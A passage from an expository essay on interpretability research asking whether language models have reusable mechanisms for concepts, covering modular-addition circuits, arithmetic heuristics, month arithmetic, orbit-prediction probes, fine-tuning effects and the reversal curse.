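Here *k* is the number of directions the probe uses and *d* is the number of activations. For example, 10 random directions out of 2,000 would have an average share of 0.5%. If the probe's 10 directions have a share of 2%, four times as much, their engagement is 2. The researchers then subtract the engagement of a probe trained on random labels for the same words. A positive result means that predictions are more sensitive to the directions for the real property than to those for the random labels.

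The experiments covered 12 properties in two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during pretraining. In the larger model, 90% of the measurements after the first few dozen training steps were positive. For parts of speech, the probe's performance rose and then levelled off, while the sensitivity peaked early and fell to a lower level that was still above zero. How easily a probe can read a property is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it at that point in training. But the method shares some of ablation's weaknesses. It measures effects only on the next token, and if the model holds two copies of a property, it can be less sensitive to each.

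These problems weaken negative results more than positive ones. Spare copies can explain why an ablation has no effect, but not why editing one square of a board leads to the right new moves, so the Othello result still holds. The finding that BERT uses parts of speech also holds, because removing random directions did almost no harm and restoring the labels repaired the damage. The "antonym" experiments establish that function heads can drive the answers and that concept vectors can influence them, but it is still unknown whether models normally need the concept heads. The toxicity experiment still shows that the model can choose its next token without some of the features behind the probe's score. Ying and colleagues found that adding a general truth direction did not improve factual answers, which is likewise only weak evidence that models don't use such a direction.

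Researchers could test whether a model has a reusable mechanism for toxicity by disabling the same features during three tasks: deciding which comments to delete, rewriting an insult politely, and predicting how the insult's target will react. If performance dropped on all three but not on equally difficult tasks about other subjects, that would be much better evidence of a shared concept than any change in the next token.

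## Reverse-engineered mechanisms and how widely they are reused

Disabling a group of features can show that a model depends on them, but not what it computes with them. Researchers can sometimes work out the computation step by step, and then tell which inputs it will handle correctly and which other tasks could use it. They have made the most progress on arithmetic, where answers are easy to check.

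### A network that adds angles

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small, one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not indicate that 8 comes after 7. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network could correctly add nearly all the remaining pairs.

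Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum, 450°, is a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3, so 7 + 8 = 3 on the clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

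sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For the 12-hour clock, *w* is 2π/12. With *a* = 7 and *b* = 8, the first line gives 0 and the second gives 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Here the score is cos(2π(15 − *c*)/12), which reaches its maximum of 1 at *c* = 3, because 15 − 3 = 12, which is one full turn of the clock.

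The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network solves this by using several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, and adding up the scores. The table shows how a second hand that moves five times as fast would help on the clock:

| Possible answer to 7 + 8 | Ordinary hand | Fast hand | Total |
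|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five speeds. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each of the numbers next to it about −2. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed these five speeds from the computation, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

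This explains why the network succeeds on new pairs. It only has to learn a position for each of 113 numbers, and each number occurs in dozens of training pairs. Once the positions are right, the same procedure works for every pair, including the 70% left out of training.

The procedure does not extend to multiplication, because adding the angles of 9 and 27 can only give 36. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of network on multiplication modulo 113 and found that it had put the numbers in a different order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Since 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves 17 after subtracting 113 twice. The network ordered the numbers by exponent, with 9, 27 and 17 at positions 2, 3 and 5, and then added angles as before. In that order,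 97% of its neurons (the individual units of a network) followed a simple wave pattern, compared with none in the ordinary order.

The trick of adding angles is therefore useful for both operations, but a network trained on addition would have to relearn which angle represents each number before it could multiply. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that a network uses this trick. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings lead to different circuits (sets of components that together carry out a computation) for the same sums.

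### Many rules or one procedure?

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found neurons that each follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to different conditions, such as the first number being even. Each rule makes the right answer, 158, only a little more likely, but together they make it the most probable one. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

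About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the arithmetic behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 91% of these neurons fitted one of the researchers' types of rule. Disabling all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The model has no single mechanism for arithmetic, since about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations mattered for that operation alone. The rest also served at least one other operation.

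Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about much the same models. They found that the models place the numbers from 0 to 99 along a straight line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which together resemble a helix. Some attention heads copy the helix positions of both numbers to the end of the problem, the next layers compute the position of the sum, and later layers turn that position into an answer. On this account, a language model adds in much the same way as Nanda and colleagues' network.

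Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, copying over only the part of the activations that the helix describes. This achieved 86% of the effect of copying all the activations for addition and 95% for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5, so other tasks seem to use something more than the helix. They could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two angles, and they say this method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

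The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results implements a rule of thumb and is also part of a circle that repeats every 2 numbers. The disagreement is about whether the rules form a procedure or are an assortment that happens to work for most problems.

### The same neurons for sums and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours of the day. The researchers had expected it to count around a circle of twelve months instead, since its activations arrange the months in a circle.

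Twenty-eight neurons in one layer do most of the adding. Groups of them handle circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. When the model calculates what time it is four hours after 18:00, one group indicates that the sum is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and so on, until 22 is the only number that fits. Disabling the 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

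The best evidence of reuse comes from patching activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from the question about August into a sum, it often answered 14, sometimes 114, but never a month.

Patching also explained many of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. But in 63% of the interventions on months questions that it had answered wrongly, the patched activations led to the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the model cannot add in this context.

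This mechanism is reusable, since the same neurons represent a sum for four tasks that need one. How widely it is reused is less certain, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require counting forwards. The model was also surprisingly bad at modular arithmetic when asked to do it explicitly, although it needs something equivalent to turn 14 into February.

### Addition in texts without sums

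Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active in texts that contain no sum. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature was active as the model predicted the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. The researchers found these cases by searching for texts that activated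 the feature, so the cases show that the model reuses it in very different settings, but not how reliably the model adds in them.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but it had not used that method. It probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately developed its own way of adding during training. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats this as a case where a model can both do something and explain it, but the two abilities aren't connected. The explanation would still teach a child to add, but it is wrong about how the model adds, so anyone who trusted it would expect the wrong strengths and weaknesses from the model.

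Later work studied reuse more systematically. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identified the most important neurons separately for plain sums, computer code and word problems. The highest-ranked neurons formed a small core shared by all three formats, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that this sharing predicts whether a model's skill carries over to a new format, even for individual problems. If this result holds more widely, researchers could use a model's circuits to predict where it will fail.

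| System | One mechanism? | Reused for | Known range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, with five circles in parallel | Nothing else, as it has only one task | All pairs modulo 113 |
| Four language models (Nikankin and colleagues) | Many separate rules | More than half of the important neurons serve several operations | Numbers up to about 1,000, with errors |
| Three language models (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Perhaps one method among several | Addition and subtraction, other tasks in part | Numbers from 0 to 99 |
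| Llama 3.1 8B (Feucht and colleagues) | Yes, with 28 neurons in groups | Sums, months, weekdays and hours | Small sums, counting forwards |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Two pathways that complement each other | Sums, references and tables | The examples studied |

The best language models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in this table and may add numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models share the mechanism they found.

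### When a network learns a rule instead of a cue

Whether a network acquires a general mechanism may depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated this with a puzzle in which a network sees an example such as "dog cat dog", followed by "sun moon", and has to predict the next word. The example has the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "sun". If the example were "dog cat cat" (ABB), it should be "moon". The experiments used arbitrary symbols instead of words. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, most of them about the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early language model.

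A network can solve the puzzle by comparing the third word with the first two. But Li and Webb also made biased training sets, in which half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. If "dog" is always an A and "cat" always a B, the network can identify the pattern from the third word alone. The test reversed these roles. Given "cat dog cat", a network that relies on this cue will treat the final "cat" as a B, as in training, so it will mistake the pattern for ABB and answer "moon" instead of the correct "sun".

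With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained on fully biased data were almost perfect on new puzzles of the familiar kind but failed when the roles were reversed. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed both tests, even after fully biased training. Learning the usual role of every word is harder when there are thousands of them, which probably makes networks more likely to learn the comparison instead.

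Li and Webb also calculated the average difference between the networks' activations at the third word in ABA and ABB examples, and used it to switch one pattern to the other without changing any words. If a network represents the pattern separately from the words, it should then give the answer that fits the other pattern. In one set of networks, this worked in 98% of cases after unbiased training and almost never after fully biased training, although all of these networks did well on the familiar puzzles.

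Other kinds of variety also helped. With unbiased data and 100 words, the switch worked in 5% of cases when there were two patterns to learn and in 95% when there were ten. These figures come from networks that had just learned the task. With much longer training on the small vocabulary, the general mechanism eventually appeared anyway. It also appeared in much simpler networks without attention heads, so the transformer design isn't essential.

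These results give some reason to expect general mechanisms in language models, whose training text is extremely varied. But a model may still lack a general mechanism for a particular concept, because even a large body of text can be biased about one thing, as when nearly all toxic comments contain swear words. Li and Webb's networks also reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in pretrained models solving such puzzles.

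### Good and bad mechanisms in one model

A model can have a general mechanism and still answer by other means. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its training pairs and gradually developed a circuit for adding angles alongside the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorised answers faded, which happened because training penalised large parameters. Language models usually keep their cruder mechanisms, so Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a given model uses for a given task, rather than how sophisticated language models are in general.

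In their later paper, the same two philosophers collect cases where cruder mechanisms determine a model's output despite the presence of more reliable ones. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly identifies whether a conclusion follows from two premises, based on their logical form. Other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are, and can outweigh this circuit when a valid argument has absurd premises. On a task that involves balancing brackets, researchers raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening its more reliable components. The model could already do the task in the sense that the necessary components were present and active.

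Another reason it is hard to show that a model lacks a circuit for a task is that it may have several. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, each time discouraging the search from reusing connections it had already found. The study found several sets with little overlap. So if a known circuit is inactive in a new domain, the model may be using another that works just as well.

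### Can a collection of heuristics be a general capacity?

Queloz and Beckmann call it a fallacy to conclude that a model doesn't understand a task because one of its mechanisms is a simple heuristic, since heuristics can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, Claude computes 36 + 59 with one pathway that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the answer is the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit. Any other number with that last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, and so more than 5 away from the estimate. Neither pathway can add on its own, but together they always give the right sum as long as the estimate is that close and the last digit is correct.

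The schoolbook method of addition also relies on memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, and no single circle in Nanda and colleagues' network is enough to find the answer. Having simple parts doesn't disqualify a mechanism, because all mechanisms have them.

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are unreliable in places. For example, a neuron for even first numbers may respond to most of them but miss 226. When the model got a problem wrong, slightly more rules applied than when it got one right, but together they gave the correct answer less support. The schoolbook method is guaranteed to work for numbers of any length because it repeats one reliable step, but rules that developed separately have no such guarantee. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic will require fundamental changes to how developers build and train models. That seems too pessimistic as a forecast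 of what models can do, since a model can also write out the steps of a long sum, but they may be right about sums that a model does in one go.

The number of parts is therefore a poor guide. Two better tests are whether the parts together determine the right answer throughout the range, and whether other tasks use them. Queloz and Beckmann's definition of understanding covers only the first. It requires a sound combination of mechanisms that the model applies correctly and that controls its output. They treat whether understanding in one task carries over to another as a separate empirical question. A model could meet their definition for addition and still have only a predictive skill.

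For small sums, Llama's 28 neurons do well on both questions. The case is weaker for arithmetic as a whole, because many neurons serve only one operation. Testing a question that Feucht and colleagues left for later, "Which month is four months before July?", would help show how far the reuse extends. If disabling the same neurons made the answer wrong, and patching from "7 − 4 =" produced "March", the mechanism would serve subtraction as well as counting forwards.

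## Retraining a model on new tasks that need the same concept

Llama could already add months and hours when Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible. Teaching a model a task it has never done is a harder test of reuse. Someone who knows where cities are can learn from a few examples to sort them by which side of an unfamiliar border they lie on, and she will use location to guess about other cities. Similarly, if a model has a reusable mechanism for a concept, it should be able to learn from a few examples how to do a new task that needs the concept. When those examples are consistent with several answers, its guesses should depend on the concept.

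A set of examples nearly always fits several rules. After 2, 4, 8, one learner may double to get 16, while another may add 2, then 4, then 6 to get 14. A learner's tendency to settle on some rules rather than others is its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this tendency to test what a pretrained model has learned. A foundation model is a pretrained model that people adapt to many tasks. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, retrains the model many times on small sets of examples and compares the results, whereas ordinary probes read the model's activations.

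### Coin tosses for positions and boards

In Vafa and colleagues' simplest case, an agent moves along a line with five positions, always starting at position 1. Each text is a list of moves, which can be left, right or stay. For example, "right, right, stay" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move. Because the moves were random, a network could learn only which ones are legal, given that the agent can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5. After training, the networks' top prediction was always a legal move.

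The probe then tests whether a network treats lists of moves alike when they end at the same position:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it the label 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final position.
3. Have the fine-tuned network label new lists.
4. Return to the pretrained network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.
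5. Take pairs of new lists and count how often the network gave both the same label.

Let *m*(*x*) be the label that a fine-tuned network gives to the list *x*. The probe has two measures:

respecting state = P(*m*(*x*₁) = *m*(*x*₂), if both lists end at the same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*₁) = *m*(*x*₂), if they end at different positions)

Both are necessary, because a network that gave every list the same label would be perfect on the first measure and fail completely on the second. Two positions get the same label in half of all coin tosses, so even a perfect network would often agree on lists that end in different places. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They applied the same method to Othello, where the state is the whole board. The table includes results for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older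 kind of network that reads a text one token at a time:

| Network | Line: respecting / distinguishing state | Othello: respecting / distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 / 0.677 | 0.703 / 0.624 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.268 / 0.742 | 0.708 / 0.843 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 / 0.921 | 0.563 / 0.610 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.456 / 0.718 | 0.438 / 0.681 |

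The pretrained transformer never predicted an illegal move on the line, but after retraining it often gave different labels to lists of moves that end at the same position. In Othello, 99.9% of its top predictions were legal, but after retraining it was no better than an untrained transformer at giving the same label to move lists that lead to the same board, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards.

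Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, since predicting moves requires only that information. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was lower when two boards had the same legal moves (0.458) than when they did not (0.625). When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, because those edits tested only whether the network uses the board to predict legal moves.

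Pretraining did help with three less artificial tasks: predicting which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for the untrained one. Pretraining improved results on all three tasks for all five kinds of network that Vafa and colleagues tested. Labelling every board by coin toss is an odd task by comparison. A person who knows Othello would expect two boards that differ by one disc to have the same label more often than not, and this would lower her score on the measure for distinguishing boards. She would still give the same board the same label every time, so the measure for respecting state is fairer.

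### From orbits to forces

The most striking results come from astronomy. Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The same law applies to many problems that can't be solved with Kepler's ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

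The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

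According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on its relative position and velocity and on the masses, which together make up the state. These are continuous quantities, so Vafa and colleagues replaced the coin tosses with random linear functions of the state and measured how close the outputs for two inputs were:

closeness(*x*₁, *x*₂) = −average of (*m*(*x*₁) − *m*(*x*₂))² over the 100 retrained models

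They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the state directly. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it would give similar outputs whenever the oracle does. Instead, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to output the force itself. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the transformer's predictions of the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of the fine-tuned transformer's outputs, which they called galaxies:

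| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The search program can find the law when it is there, since it did so in all five samples of an oracle's predictions. The oracle simply looked up the two training examples with the most similar states, but it was also given the masses, which the transformer had to infer from the orbits.

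Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. If no simple formula fits that function, the search program will probably return a different bad fit for each sample. The table is therefore good evidence that the outputs don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network switches between laws.

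The researchers couldn't fine-tune the commercial language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the size of the force at the other 440. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were.

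Anyone who suspected gravity could have done this with a single known value, because the masses don't change within a system. In the example prompt, the star is at (0, 0) and the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that by the squared distance, 728.3, gives 0.02118. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be 0.02118 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although all three could surely have stated Newton's law. They may not have recognised that it was relevant, as with the unprompted questions about Mary and the mouldy crisps. Having to write 450 numbers in one answer may also have caused mistakes. These models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones would do.

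### Changing what the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the transformer's failure to its training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear reading of the tokens' internal representations explained only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map would have trouble computing distances and the forces that depend on them.

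Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training solved this, because the networks learned to correct for small deviations.

These networks predicted orbits well, but how much they encoded about forces depended on how many past positions they could see. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained:

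| Positions visible | Forces | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network that sees many past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler would have done. This is harder with only two positions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a network limited to two computes forces instead. The network that saw more positions made better predictions many steps ahead, so a developer who cared only about predicting orbits would choose it, even though it encodes forces less accurately.

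A network may fail to transfer because the new task needs a different concept from the one it learned. For example, a network that has learned that orbits are ellipses has learned something real about orbits, but it may still fail to learn forces. A tester checking for only one concept could mistake what the network learned for a collection of unrelated tricks.

Liu and colleagues' evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than their probe scores suggest. Over a short time step,

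next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A planet that has just moved from position 10 to 11 would reach 12 next without gravity. If it only reaches 11.9, gravity accounts for the difference of −0.1. Anyone with all three positions can therefore estimate the acceleration, and hence the force, by adding and subtracting them. A linear probe can do the same, so it can usually read the force from a network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two, however the network makes that prediction.

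Liu and colleagues' problem was also easier, because every orbit in their data had the same central mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied between half and five times that of the sun. A planet with a given position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, so two positions would not have been enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues showed that the set-up affects what a probe can read. They did not retrain their networks to output forces, so they did not show that their network would pass the test that the earlier one failed.

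### Damage done by the test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the untouched network. On 50 sets of systems outside the training range, they measured the correlation between predicted and true forces:

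| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the untouched network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 (± 0.35) |

The low score on the raw positions indicates that the network's own computation largely made the force readable. After full fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while the masses were as readable as before. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces correlated at about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

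Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1. With so little variety, a network can reduce its error by methods that fail elsewhere. But the probe seems to have had 10,000 labelled examples from systems as varied as those in pretraining. The comparison of 0.91 with 0.05 therefore combines the effects of leaving the network unchanged and using better examples, and only a comparison on the same examples could separate them. Narrow data also can't explain all of Vafa and colleagues' results. Their experiment on our solar system used one star, but their larger experiment used stars of many different masses and still produced nonsensical formulas.

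The untouched network also encoded gravity incompletely. A correlation of 0.91 means that the probe's output accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force, and Liu and colleagues regarded 90% as only a partial encoding. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their probe contained the term 0.1/*r*², which has the right dependence on distance but leaves out both masses. The formula added to this a term involving the distance and the star's mass that is not in Newton's law.

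Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulations of exploding stars, which the networks never learned to predict well. A linear probe's predictions of the energy of the gas had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, but full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71. The fine-tuned network had probably learned the task from the new examples, just as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

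### Does the model have a structure that fine-tuning can't use?

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied a network that learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. All seven tasks depend on the same map. The training data contained the answers and a code number for each city, but not the coordinates. Even so, a recognisable map of the world appeared in the network's activations.

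Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time with examples that included them. If the network had placed the new cities on its map, it should have been able to use them in the other six tasks. Fine-tuning on angles made it much better at Atlantis questions in all the tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances.

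Training on distances and a second task together was often worse than training on the better of the two alone. When the network's training included distances, a probe trained on ordinary cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much. A network that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed those cities as accurately as any other, so their location was not inherently difficult.

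Park concludes that a network can use a shared structure to compute answers even when fine-tuning does not update it. Fine-tuning changes whichever parameters reduce the error on the new examples, and may leave the map unchanged. The networks were small and Park did not identify the mechanism, but the experiment shows that a network can use a map when fine-tuned on one new task and fail to use it when fine-tuned on another. A researcher who had tested only distances might have concluded that there was no shared map.

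A failed transfer is therefore evidence about a pretrained model combined with a particular training procedure and a particular set of examples. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a set of examples into a predictor. Their results are evidence that a little fine-tuning won't adapt the orbit model to other physics problems, but much weaker evidence about what the model computes before fine-tuning. The model may still use the concept in its original task, just as Wu's map user can use an old map without being able to draw a new one.

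A successful probe also doesn't show that a network can use what the probe reads. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a program that swings a pole upright on a moving cart. They gave it a perfect representation of the state of the cart and pole, but added noise to its predictions of how the state would change. Probes still read the state perfectly while the program's performance fell. Similarly, a probe for force could succeed on a network that never uses the force to predict an orbit.

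To find out whether the network uses the force value that can be read from it, researchers would have to change that value before any fine-tuning and check whether the predicted path bends accordingly. None of the three orbit studies did this, so we can say only that the network has information about force. If the path did bend as Newton's law requires, it would be fair to say that the network has a mechanism for computing force, even if fine-tuning couldn't put it to any other use. But that mechanism would serve only one task, and a general capacity would have to be reusable on others.

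### Facts learned in training and facts in the prompt

Language models have a similar problem with new facts, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The models failed when they were given the description first and had to supply the name. The fact is the same in either order, so one might conclude that the models didn't understand what a director is.

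Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this conclusion with the same invented celebrities. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. The model learned about some celebrities only from sentences that began with the name, and then had to choose the right name for a description from four options. It was almost never right after fine-tuning, but almost always right when the prompt contained all the training sentences.

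A score near zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also included sentences that ended with other celebrities' names, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description. It had apparently learned which names tend to end a sentence. The score therefore understates what the model had learned about Daphne Barrington, though it had clearly not learned the fact in a form it could use in both directions.

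Lampinen and colleagues also used nonsense words, so that the model could not rely on anything from pretraining:

| What the model learned | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Somewhat better with the information in the prompt |
| All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Much better with the information in the prompt |
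| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals and conclusions from several facts | Better with the information in the prompt |
| Only the parent category of an invented category | Everything that follows from this | Hard both ways |

After fine-tuning, the model did better than chance on the second task, perhaps because associations alone sometimes suggest the right conclusion. If "troff" goes with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp", a model may link "troff" to "yomp" without any logic. That method fails for other forms of argument, for example if "all" becomes "some". The fine-tuned model could also reverse some of the facts in the articles. Lampinen and colleagues point out that related facts may help here. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has another way to connect eagles with birds.

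The reversal curse is thus poor evidence that a model lacks the concept of a director, or of being more dangerous. The same model could often reverse a relation when the fact was in its prompt, but fine-tuning had stored the fact in a way that kept the model from applying this ability to it. The problem with forces was the opposite, since researchers could read the fact from the network but had no evidence that the network could reason with it. All the main experiments used one model from 2024, and newer models may handle some of these cases better, but any test that teaches a model something new by fine-tuning still also tests how well fine-tuning works.

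Lampinen and colleagues found a way to reduce the gap. They gave a language model the training documents in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the enlarged data did much better, and often beat the same model with the original documents in its prompt. The added sentences only stated conclusions about the invented world that already followed from the documents, but that the model had failed to draw after fine-tuning on the documents alone.
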